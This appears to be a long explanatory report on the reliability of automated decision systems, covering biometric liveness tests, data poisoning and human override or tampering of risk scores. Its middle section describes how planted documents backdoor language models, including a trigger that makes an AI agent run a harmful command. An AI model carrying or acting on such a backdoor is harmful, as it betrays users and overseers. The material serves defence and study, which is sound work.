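In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security tested 18 commercial liveness systems, six active and 12 passive, in its Remote Identity Validation Rally. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the 12 passive systems met the department's minimum standard for accepting honest users, but only one met the standard for detecting attacks. Of the six active systems, two met the standard for honest users and three met the standard for attacks. The department published the results without company names, but Paravision and Idemia have identified their own systems.

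The table applies the error rates of three of the better systems to the example of 100,000 checks.

| System | Honest users refused | Attacks missed | Honest people turned away | Impostors admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | Below 0.5% | 1.7% | Fewer than 500 | 8 or 9 |
| Idemia (active) | 4.8% | 3.3% | 4,776 | 16 or 17 |
| Unnamed active system | About 6% | 0% | About 5,970 | 0 |

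The unnamed system stopped every attack in the test but would turn away almost 6,000 honest people. Paravision's system did well on both measures, so a better product can reduce both errors. All the attacks were presented to the camera, so the results do not show how any of the systems would handle injected video.

The other steps of the check had problems too. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that none of the seven document systems was robust. One met the security target, and another met the target for accepting genuine documents. Face comparison was better. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that 10 of 16 systems met all the minimum standards and five met stricter goals.

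An impostor can also improve the odds of a false match by choosing a victim from their own demographic group. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that in an earlier round of the department's tests, most face comparison systems rejected more than 99.99 percent of random impostors, but impostors from the victim's demographic group succeeded ten times as often. A system that wrongly matches 1 in 10,000 random impostors might therefore match 1 in 1,000 from the victim's group.

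Tests in good laboratory conditions can understate how often a product rejects honest users. With funding from the department, Howard and colleagues photographed 634 volunteers on three models of smartphone and ran the images through nine passive liveness systems. The suppliers had set their systems to reject about 1 percent of honest users. The researchers then counted how many systems rejected less than 3 percent on all three phones.

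| Conditions | Systems below 3% on every phone |
|---|---|
| Office light, with staff guiding the volunteer | 7 of 9 |
| Office light, with an app taking the picture automatically | 4 of 9 |
| Low light, with staff guiding the volunteer | 1 of 9 |

One system refused almost nobody in office light, but in low light it refused 66 percent of honest users on an iPhone 14 and 4 percent on a Samsung Galaxy S22. From all the results, the researchers estimated that a typical system would refuse 1.4 percent of honest users in office light, 2.8 percent with automatic capture and 5.4 percent in low light. In the example of 100,000 checks, a typical system would refuse about 1,400 honest people if everyone were in office light and about 5,400 if everyone were in low light. The volunteers were all genuine, so the study can't show whether the systems that refused more people would also have caught more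 attacks.

### Differences between groups of users

In the earlier round of government tests, active liveness systems wrongly refused 9 percent of people aged 18 to 45 and 20 percent of those aged 46 and over. Passive systems, which require no action from the user, worked more consistently.

The largest of these studies, *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024), covered the entire check, from document to decision. It was done with the US General Services Administration, and 3,991 people tried five commercial products on their own phones, in their own surroundings. The best product wrongly refused 10.5 percent of them and the worst 53.1 percent. These figures are much higher than most of the liveness results, partly because a problem at any step, such as a blurred photo of a driving licence, can cause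 a refusal.

One product, which refused 15.8 percent of people overall, refused Black participants and people with darker skin more often than chance could easily explain. Another was more lenient towards Asian American and Pacific Islander participants. The researchers called a product inequitable only if some group's refusal rate fell outside a statistical margin around the average. For the best product, that margin ran from 6 to 15 percent, so a group could have been refused 40 percent more often than average without the difference being counted as clear. Another limit of this approach is that a product can treat groups alike and still refuse most people, as the one that refused more than half of all participants shows.

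NIST's rule sets a stricter limit on differences between groups but covers only the biometric part of the check. No group's error rate may be more than 25 percent higher than the overall rate. For example, if the face comparison fails for 0.6 percent of all genuine users, it may fail for at most 0.75 percent of those in any one group. The service has to use the same threshold for everyone, so it can't meet the rule by making the test easier for one group. It must also have independent organisations periodically test its software, including its performance across groups, and publish the results.

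### Official figures on fraud

Government figures on identity fraud are large, but they don't separate out cases involving faked faces. In a July alert about fraud against federal student aid, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, FinCEN (2026), cited the Department of Education's announcement that it had prevented more than $1 billion of such fraud in 2025. That total covers student-aid fraud in general, and it counts money the department stopped from going out rather than money impostors obtained.

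In November 2024 FinCEN reported that banks had been filing more reports of suspected deepfakes since 2023, often involving altered or invented identity documents. Better detection could explain some of that rise.

India's Home Ministry warned in June 2026 about deepfakes that defeat face and liveness checks. Fraudsters may first lure a victim into a video call to record their expressions, according to ETV Bharat's *AI-Generated Deepfake Being Used To Bypass KYC, Facial Authentication* (2026). The ministry advised people to lock their biometric profiles where they can. Locking an Aadhaar profile blocks face authentication, so even a perfect fake fails, but this protects only people who know about the lock and use it.

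Operators can count only the attacks they detect, because an impostor who passes looks like any other customer until something goes wrong. NIST requires identity services to let people report that someone may have impersonated them, and to investigate those reports. If operators traced each confirmed case back to the original check, they could at least learn which kind of attack succeeded and which step failed to detect it.

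## The 250-document experiment on corrupted training data

If an operator trains a new model on records that include undetected impostors, the model may learn to accept similar applications. In data poisoning, someone deliberately adds bad examples to the training data.

In October 2025, the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment in which 250 corrupted documents were enough for an attack to succeed, even on a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which for a large language model would be an impractical amount of text.

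### How the experiment worked

A language model first learns from a huge collection of text, mostly from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

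The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through this text. Each contained some ordinary writing, a trigger phrase and a run of random tokens. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger is in the model's input. In this case, the model would produce gibberish. They also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained every combination three times, which made 72 models.

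The backdoor worked in models of every size when the training data included 250 corrupted documents, but 100 documents did not produce a reliable backdoor in any model. The researchers measured the backdoor's effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger already means noticeably damaged text, and by the end of training the rise was more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's.

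Further tests on existing models gave similar results. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen, whether they made up 0.1 or 5 percent of the data. In another, the researchers fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely weakened the backdoor.

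A likely reason is that the trigger appears only in the planted documents, so extra clean text doesn't change what the model learns about it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that general damage, meaning loss of quality on clean text, depends instead on the share of the data that is corrupted, roughly as a power law. An attacker who wanted to make a large model worse at everything would therefore need far more than 250 documents.

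### What it did not test

The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that does little harm. The study also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into a usable assistant. When the researchers continued training on only clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

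The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker has to get them past the developer. Anthropic considers this the main obstacle, since an attacker who could guarantee that a developer would include one web page could make that page longer. It also thinks defenders have some advantage, because they can inspect the data and the finished model after the attacker has chosen what to plant.

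### Follow-up work in 2026

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on someone else's web page would end up in training data. They planted comments in stored copies of pages rather than on live sites. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4 percent had comments. Software that extracts a page's text kept 72 percent of the planted comments, and 5.5 percent of those then got through the filters that developers use to remove poor text. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that a planted comment would reach training data from about 0.13 percent of pages.

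At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 comments into the data. Graf and colleagues think an attacker could do this with automated commenting, although they accept that websites' bot protection might make it harder. The comments averaged only about 38 words, while the planted documents in the 2025 experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might have a much weaker effect.

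In a separate test, the researchers pretrained models on data in which 0.1 percent of the tokens favoured one company over a competitor. A model with 1.3 billion parameters then preferred that company 19 percentage points more often than a model trained on clean data. Further training on clean conversations reduced the difference to 2.6 points. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept more of the effect, with its difference falling from 18.6 points to 7.4.

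Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite relationship with model size. They planted a backdoor that made an AI agent (a model that can operate a computer) run a harmful command, then trained the models through three later stages on clean data. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of test prompts, compared with 51.9 percent for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1 percent for one with 0.6 billion. The two findings may differ because clean conversations can correct a general preference but never contain a secret trigger.

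These results required a dose of 0.1 percent, or about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the weaker trigger, the largest model ran the command on only 1.4 percent of prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. That figure is uncertain because it comes from a single training run, and a dose 20 times larger gave only 0.8 percent. The number 250 is therefore not a general threshold, since a harmful action that has to survive later training can take many more documents than gibberish output measured right after pretraining.

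Training on clean data after an attack gives unpredictable protection. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), training on clean examples of preferred answers disabled a backdoor from an earlier round of fine-tuning. The same method barely affected the backdoor that Hu and colleagues had planted in pretraining. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes that retraining on trusted data does not protect against every attack.

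### Decision systems that keep learning

Many decision systems learn from information that the public can influence. A spam filter may learn from the messages that users report, so people can mislead it with false reports. A search engine that learns from clicks has the same weakness. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) simulated users who deliberately clicked on irrelevant documents, training the ranking system to treat those documents as relevant.

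Like fraud detectors, malware detectors need continual retraining as criminals change their methods. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) tested the effect of planting malware labeled "harmless" among the files used for retraining. When the planted samples made up 2.85 percent of the data, the detector missed about one malicious file in seven (86 percent recall). Its overall accuracy was still 93 percent, and it wrongly flagged fewer than 1 percent of harmless files. When the planted samples were labeled correctly, performance remained stable.

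An attacker can corrupt an operator's training labels without having access to them. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes how someone can submit slightly altered programs to a public antivirus service, which then mislabels them. Developers who collect the service's labels pass the mistakes on to their own detectors.

A system can also learn from its own mistakes as if they were facts. If a fraud check approves a false claim and nobody reports it, the operator may store the claim as an example of an honest one. False entries can be harmful even when the operator learns the true outcome. Suppose the European bank had trained its next credit score on the records its loan officers had altered. Many applicants with low recorded liabilities would have defaulted, because their true liabilities were higher. Having few debts might then have counted less in an honest applicant's favor under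 the new score.

### Planted medical misinformation

A model can also learn false medical claims from public text. Researchers at New York University tested this by adding false medical articles written by AI to the Pile, a popular collection of training text. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises their study, which appeared in *Nature Medicine*. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001 percent) took 2,000 articles and led to 4.8 percent more harmful content.

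The researchers measured harm by how often the model completed a prompt with harmful medical content. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the poisoned models' scores on standard language tests did not change. TechSpot adds that the models also produced more harmful content about medical subjects the researchers had not targeted. An operator who tested only the targeted subject would therefore underestimate the damage.

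The researchers calculated that a similar attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles. This calculation keeps the share of false text at 0.001 percent, so it assumes that the share matters, while the 250-document experiment suggests that the number of documents does. Both could be right, because nothing in clean text contradicts a secret trigger, but many true statements contradict a false claim about a vaccine, and a larger dataset probably contains more of them.

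As a defence, the team checked the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts. NYU Langone, the university's health system, reports that this caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content from poisoned models in a simulation. According to the clinical review, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 85.7 percent. These figures imply a precision of about 80 percent, so about one flag in five was a false alarm. Precision would be lower in a hospital where harmful answers were rarer than in the simulation. The check works whatever caused the error, including honest mistakes in the training data, but the database must be correct and cover the subject.

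A hospital may face more urgent risks than planted training data. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* says prompt injection is often more pressing for tools that look up documents while answering, but it still advises developers and health systems to test for planted misinformation and not to rely on benchmark scores alone.

### Recording sources and limiting their influence

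Data provenance is a record of where each piece of training data came from, when the developer collected it and what happened to it afterwards. Sackley argues in *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance* that AI governance has concentrated on the behaviour of finished systems and neglected the data that goes into them. A developer who discovers one planted document can use provenance to find everything else from the same source, although provenance does not show that a document is true.

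It can also reveal substitutions. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and the files at those addresses can change after the list is published. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01 percent of one such dataset, with about 400 million images, for about $60. If the publisher also stores a digital fingerprint of each original file, developers can reject replacements, but they lose files that someone changed for innocent reasons too.

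Graf and colleagues recommend separating comments from a page's main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. Developers who discard all comments lose useful discussions and still miss text planted elsewhere on the page. The New York team showed that an attacker could hide a false article in a page's code, where readers would not see it, much as job applicants hide text in résumés.

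Operators can also limit the influence of any one source. A spam filter can count only a few reports from each account, and a developer can cap the amount of text from each website. This stops one source from dominating the data but is less effective against an attacker who uses many accounts or posts comments on many sites. Login requirements and limits on how fast people can post make such campaigns harder, but they also inconvenience ordinary users.

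### Filtering and testing

Filters can screen data for planted examples before training. The malware study tested one that caught 95.6 percent of heavily altered samples and kept 84.5 percent of clean data. If 300 out of 10,000 samples were planted and heavily altered, such a filter would remove about 287 of them, along with about 1,500 clean ones. Subtler alterations reduced the detector's recall more, so an attacker has good reason to use them instead.

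A filter also needs a rule for how much data to remove. *TraceGuard* (2026) proposes a filter that adjusts this amount to the data, but reports that it can still miss small sets of planted examples or discard a lot of clean data. Even when the amount is right, the filter has to rank the examples well. In one test, half of the data was poisoned and two methods each removed half. TraceGuard caught 92 percent of the planted examples, while a method that was given the true share but ranked the examples differently caught only 51 percent, about as many as random removal would.

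Hu and colleagues warn that filters need near-perfect recall when an attack requires few documents. But an imperfect filter can still force an attacker to plant more of them. If an attacker needs 250 documents to get through and the filter removes 95 percent of those planted, the attacker has to plant about 5,000.

Operators can also test each new model on trusted data kept out of training. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) describes an older defence that applies this idea to individual examples and rejects those that make a classifier less accurate. The trusted data must come from a source attackers can't influence, and collecting it usually means paying people to verify cases. Operators should also check recall separately, since overall accuracy hid much of the damage to the malware detector.

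Such tests seldom reveal a backdoor, because the trusted data is unlikely to contain the trigger. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5 percent on general tests, compared with 58.3 percent for a clean model. Researchers are developing tests that search a finished model for signs of poisoning. The test in *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) detected 61 to 64 of 108 poisoned models when given the task to examine, and wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

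### Returning to an earlier model

If poisoning gets past these safeguards, the operator may be able to go back to an earlier model. To know which version predates the attack, it has to keep old versions of the model and a record of the data used to train each one. Going back can be a quick repair for a spam filter or fraud check, but the older version will not detect fraud methods that appeared later, so the operator still has to remove the planted data and retrain.

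Large language models are harder to repair. If the planted text was in the pretraining data, every version built on that pretraining may contain the backdoor. Graf and colleagues note that a developer may have to retrain from scratch. A company that only rents access to someone else's model can't retrain it and depends on the supplier to keep a clean version available.

### A guarantee from 250 votes

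Most defences can fail against an attack their designers did not foresee. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, instead prove that a limited number of planted examples can't change a particular decision, whatever they contain.

Suppose an operator wants to classify insurance claims as honest or fraudulent. It divides its training data into 250 parts and trains a separate model on each. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part using only the contents of that example, so adding one example does not move any others. Training must also be repeatable, so that the same data always produces the same model. All 250 models vote on each new claim, and the majority decides.

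One planted example enters only one part, so it can change only one model and one vote. Suppose 150 models vote "honest" and 100 vote "fraudulent". In the worst case, each planted example turns an "honest" vote into a "fraudulent" one, which reduces the lead of 50 by two. After 24 planted examples the vote is still 126 to 124, so up to 24 can't change the decision. A 25th could tie the vote at 125 to 125, and the outcome would then depend on how the operator breaks ties.

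If the winning answer has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, the safe number is (*a* − *b* − 1)/2, rounded down. Here that is 49/2, which rounds down to 24. Adding or removing an example counts as one change. Altering an example counts as two, because the altered version may be assigned to a different part, so the guarantee covers only 12 altered examples.

Each decision has its own guarantee. If the models split 130 to 120 on the next claim, the guarantee covers at most four planted examples. It does not make the decision correct, since the majority can be wrong without any interference.

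### Why the vote costs accuracy

Each model learns from only one part of the data, so it is less accurate than a model trained on everything. Voting cancels out some mistakes but not those that most of the models share. Levine and Feizi tested the method on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) and 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST). The last column of the table gives the number of added or removed images at which half of the test decisions were still correct and guaranteed.

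| Data and number of parts | Training images per model | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs, 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs, 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| Digits, 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits, 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |

More parts allow a larger guarantee in principle, but only if the models still agree. On the photographs, increasing the number of parts from 50 to 250 made the vote less accurate and reduced the typical guarantee from 9 images to 5. The digits are so easy to recognise that 50 examples were enough to train a useful model.

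*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures but does not prove that no other method can give a much better guarantee, provided the individual models learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

### Why it is hard to use with large models

The method needs at least 501 models to guarantee protection against 250 planted documents, and with 501 they must all agree. If a developer divided 260 billion tokens into 501 parts, each model would get about 519 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the largest model in the 2025 experiment. Voting among such small models would not make up for what each had failed to learn.

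If the developer kept every model large, each answer would take 501 times as much computing. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, reduced the computing needed for an image classifier by making the models smaller as their number grew. With 16 parts, training took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for a single model, but classifying 50,000 images took about six to eight times as long.

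A vote can be practical for fine-tuning, which uses much less data than pretraining. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), an attacker controlled 10 percent of the examples of preferred answers. A vote among 20 models cut the success rate of one attack from 35.7 to 1.5 percent, a better result than the method guarantees. But if all the models share their pretraining, splitting the fine-tuning data does not protect against poison in the pretraining data.

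Accuracy also falls much less when an operator trusts the examples and doubts only their labels. Every model can then learn from all the examples without labels, and only the labels have to be split into parts. With 250 parts, a version of Levine and Feizi's method classified 90.3 percent of the photographs correctly and typically withstood 124 false labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) obtains stronger guarantees against false labels with fewer parts by also calculating how many changes would alter each model's vote.

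An operator that learns from user reports could adapt the method by putting all the reports from one account into the same part. In the vote of 150 to 100, the guarantee would then cover 24 dishonest accounts instead of 24 false reports, however many reports each account sent. An attacker could still open more accounts, so the guarantee would give little protection unless accounts were hard to create.

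## Officials who change or override the output

A model trained on clean data can still lead to bad decisions if officials limit what it can recommend, disregard its recommendations or alter its scores. In 2017 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed the software that advised its officers on whether to detain migrants, so that it could no longer recommend release.

### A risk tool that stopped recommending release

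The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, adopted this software in 2012 as the Risk Classification Assessment. According to Koulish and Evans (2022), in *Punishing with Impunity*, the department wanted to reduce detention by limiting it to people who might flee or endanger others. The tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor, but officers did not have to follow its recommendation. The Intercept (2020), citing government records obtained by the New York Civil Liberties Union, reported that in 2015 ICE removed an option for release on bond.

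On 5 June 2017 ICE removed the recommendation to release from its risk assessment software and cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds. The software then recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions before and after that date. Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent. The people ICE arrested are unlikely to have changed much overnight, so the sudden drop is good evidence that the software change reduced releases.

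Officers could have kept releasing the same people by overriding the tool, but they overrode its detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did. Before the change, officers had overridden well over half of the recommendations to release and almost none of those to detain. Hausman suggests that this may reflect their lack of independence, since, unlike judges, they answer to supervisors.

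ICE also changed how the tool scored the risk of flight, and Hausman could not separate the effect of this change from the effect of removing the recommendation. No one can observe whether the additional people in custody would have fled or harmed someone if ICE had released them.

### When a change by the operator is interference

Interference makes a system's decisions less suited to their purpose, but the operator can change that purpose. Homeland Security said it had removed the tool's "release" recommendation to match an executive order from President Trump, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. The order called for an end to "catch and release", the practice of freeing migrants after arrest. The tool served that aim better after June 2017, but it served the 2012 aim less well because it could no longer identify anyone as safe to release.

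ICE differs from the Colombian officials who falsified poverty scores partly because it had more authority. Those officials had access to the system but no right to decide who counted as poor, whereas an agency can normally change its own software to carry out government policy. A single ICE employee who secretly deleted the same option would clearly have been interfering.

Officials who have the authority to change a system can still mislead people who rely on its output and don't know what has changed. An officer who sees "detain" on a risk assessment may assume that the software found this person dangerous or likely to flee, but after the change the recommendation was much weaker evidence of either. ICE could instead have ordered its officers to detain nearly everyone, and they, the courts and the public would have recognised the order as policy. Hausman suggests that agencies should make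 such changes as openly as they make any other change of policy.

### Kentucky's judges after 2011

American judges often have more freedom than ICE officers to disregard a risk score. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and whether they must first pay money bail. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score and recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk.

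According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the share of these defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation. It actually rose by four points, from 63 to 67 percent, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform. The median judge overrode the recommendation in about two-thirds of cases, but some judges followed it more than 70 percent of the time and others almost never did. An override did not always keep the defendant in jail, because many could pay bail.

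*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found a larger effect on the type of bail that judges set in about 131,000 cases. Most judges already used the risk levels before the reform, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. Defendants with 13 points (moderate risk) got the lenient recommendation, while those with 14 points (high risk) did not. Albright compared how bail changed after the reform on each side of this line. In cases near the line, the recommendation alone increased decisions without money bail by 30 to 40 percent in relative terms, so a share of 30 percent would rise to about 40 percent.

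Albright argues that a recommendation protects judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the state advised the release. This fits the results, although Albright did not measure blame directly. The same concern could make officials reluctant to release someone against a recommendation to detain. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow detention recommendations just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

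The effects of a new score may also fade. Risk scores reduced pretrial detention by 8.5 percent in a large Texas county, but the reduction lasted no more than two months (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025, *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*).

### Comparing judges with the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested whether bail judges were wrong to override algorithmic recommendations, using 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain, but a high override rate does not show that they were wrong.

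A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one because the strict judge releases fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores.

The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge kept in jail, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. To estimate this, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigned judges to similar defendants almost at random. In a made-up example, one judge releases 80 percent of the defendants below a certain risk score, and 10 percent of those released commit misconduct. Another releases 90 percent of similar defendants, and 11 percent of those released commit misconduct. If the trend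 continues, the rate would be 12 percent for a judge who released all such defendants.

Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points (about 15 percent) higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90 percent of them did worse than it and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of judges did no better than random choice.

These results depend on estimates of how many people who stayed in jail would have committed misconduct if released. Without the random assignment, the researchers could only have assumed that none of them would have, or that all of them would have. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. Several ways of extending the trend gave similar results, which is reassuring, but no method can recover what these people would actually have done.

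The setting also gave judges little chance to learn more than the algorithm. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. The better judges seem to have made better use of facts in the report that the algorithm ignored. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also released fewer people after learning that an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

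### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Overrides can be more useful when the software is faulty. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool to help staff on its child welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. It used government records to give each call a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would have to be removed from home reached 18, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

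The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so staff had seen incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with staff's decisions. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30 percent of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the investigated calls that had been scored too low, and for 15 percent of the others.

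Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all calls that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, and 57 percent of those it marked by mistake. They investigated about 45 percent of calls overall, so the false warnings may have led to some unnecessary investigations.

The study can't show why staff departed from the wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff could still see the original records and had learned to assess calls before the tool existed. Staff hired later might depend on the tool more. Most of the errors were also small, and a few of the differences arose because information about a family changed after the call.

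The two studies are compatible because the bail study compared judges with an algorithm that was working as intended, while the hotline staff were correcting for a fault. People can be worse than a good algorithm on average and still be a valuable safeguard when it breaks. They can also improve decisions when the algorithm works. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave child protection workers algorithmic support in a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681. Child injury admissions fell by 21 percent, although the workers did not follow the predictions mechanically.

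### When people catch bad advice

Recent experiments show that people often miss errors they could have caught. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits difficult questions about food benefits. Some saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot whose accuracy the researchers controlled. On questions where the chatbot was sometimes wrong, caseworkers without its help answered 38 percent correctly, and a wrong suggestion lowered this by 18 percentage points. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, by about two-thirds. Caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one, and the correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. They also rejected good advice, answering only 65 percent of the hard questions correctly with a chatbot that was always right.

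People may also be less willing to correct software when it is too harsh. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 Greek teachers reviewed a piece of student work that had been marked 5 out of 10 but deserved either 8 or 2. They could see which answers were correct. When the original mark was too low, the teachers' own marks were 22 percent further from the fair mark if they thought AI, rather than a colleague, had given the original. When it was too high, the supposed source made no clear difference. Grading is very different from detention, but this bias would be more worrying in detention decisions, where a harsh error takes away someone's freedom.

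The effort needed to correct an output also affects whether people do it. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from company emissions reports. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Rewarding accuracy only partly helps. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes five experiments in which the advice was usually wrong. Participants who could see it almost stopped admitting they didn't know the answer. When the researchers paid for accuracy, participants relied on the AI less and answered more accurately, but they still admitted ignorance much less often than people without AI.

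People can reject a system's correct advice more often than they follow its wrong advice, as both groups tested in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) did. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the system's advice in 9 percent of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9 percent. An operator therefore has to find out which mistake its own staff make more often before it encourages them to override more or less.

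### Tampering between the model and the action

An override is visible if the system records both the recommendation and the decision, but tampering hides the difference between them. Suppose a benefits agency investigates every claim with a risk score of 70 or more. The model gives a claim 82, a database stores the score, and another program compares it with the threshold and sends the claim to an investigator. An employee with access to the database could change 82 to 64, and the claim would avoid investigation as if the model had scored it 64. Raising the threshold to 90 would exempt many claims at once without changing any scores. An employee could also edit the record afterwards to make an improper decision look like the software's recommendation. Testing the model would not reveal any of these changes.

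A digital signature can expose an altered score. The system that runs the model uses a secret key to calculate a code from the score, and other programs check the code with a matching public key. If anyone changes the 82 to 64, the check fails. The signature also has to cover the claim number, the time and the version of the model, or an employee could copy a genuine low score from another claim. The agency should also sign the threshold. But a signature shows only where a score came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Allegheny's faulty scores would have had valid signatures, and so would the ratings that the European bank's software calculated from false entries.

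Access limits make tampering harder. Staff who decide claims should not be able to edit scores, and nobody should be able to change a threshold without a second person's approval. These limits slow urgent repairs, and two employees can still collude to get around them. A small agency also may not have enough qualified people to divide the work.

An append-only log accepts new entries but does not let anyone change or delete old ones, so staff correct a mistake by adding another entry. To make secret changes detectable, each entry can include a digital fingerprint of the one before it. If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. An administrator with full control could recalculate every later fingerprint, so the agency should regularly give the latest one to an outside auditor. An append-only log would have preserved every attempt by the European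 bank's loan officers. It can't show actions the system never recorded, and keeping every entry permanently can conflict with a duty to delete personal data.

For each claim, the agency can then recalculate the score from a saved copy of the original inputs, using the same version of the model, and compare it with the score that staff saw. It can also check whether the action matched the recommendation and, if not, whether someone recorded an override. The agency has to check individual claims because the totals stay the same if an employee removes one suspicious claim from the investigation list and adds an innocent one.

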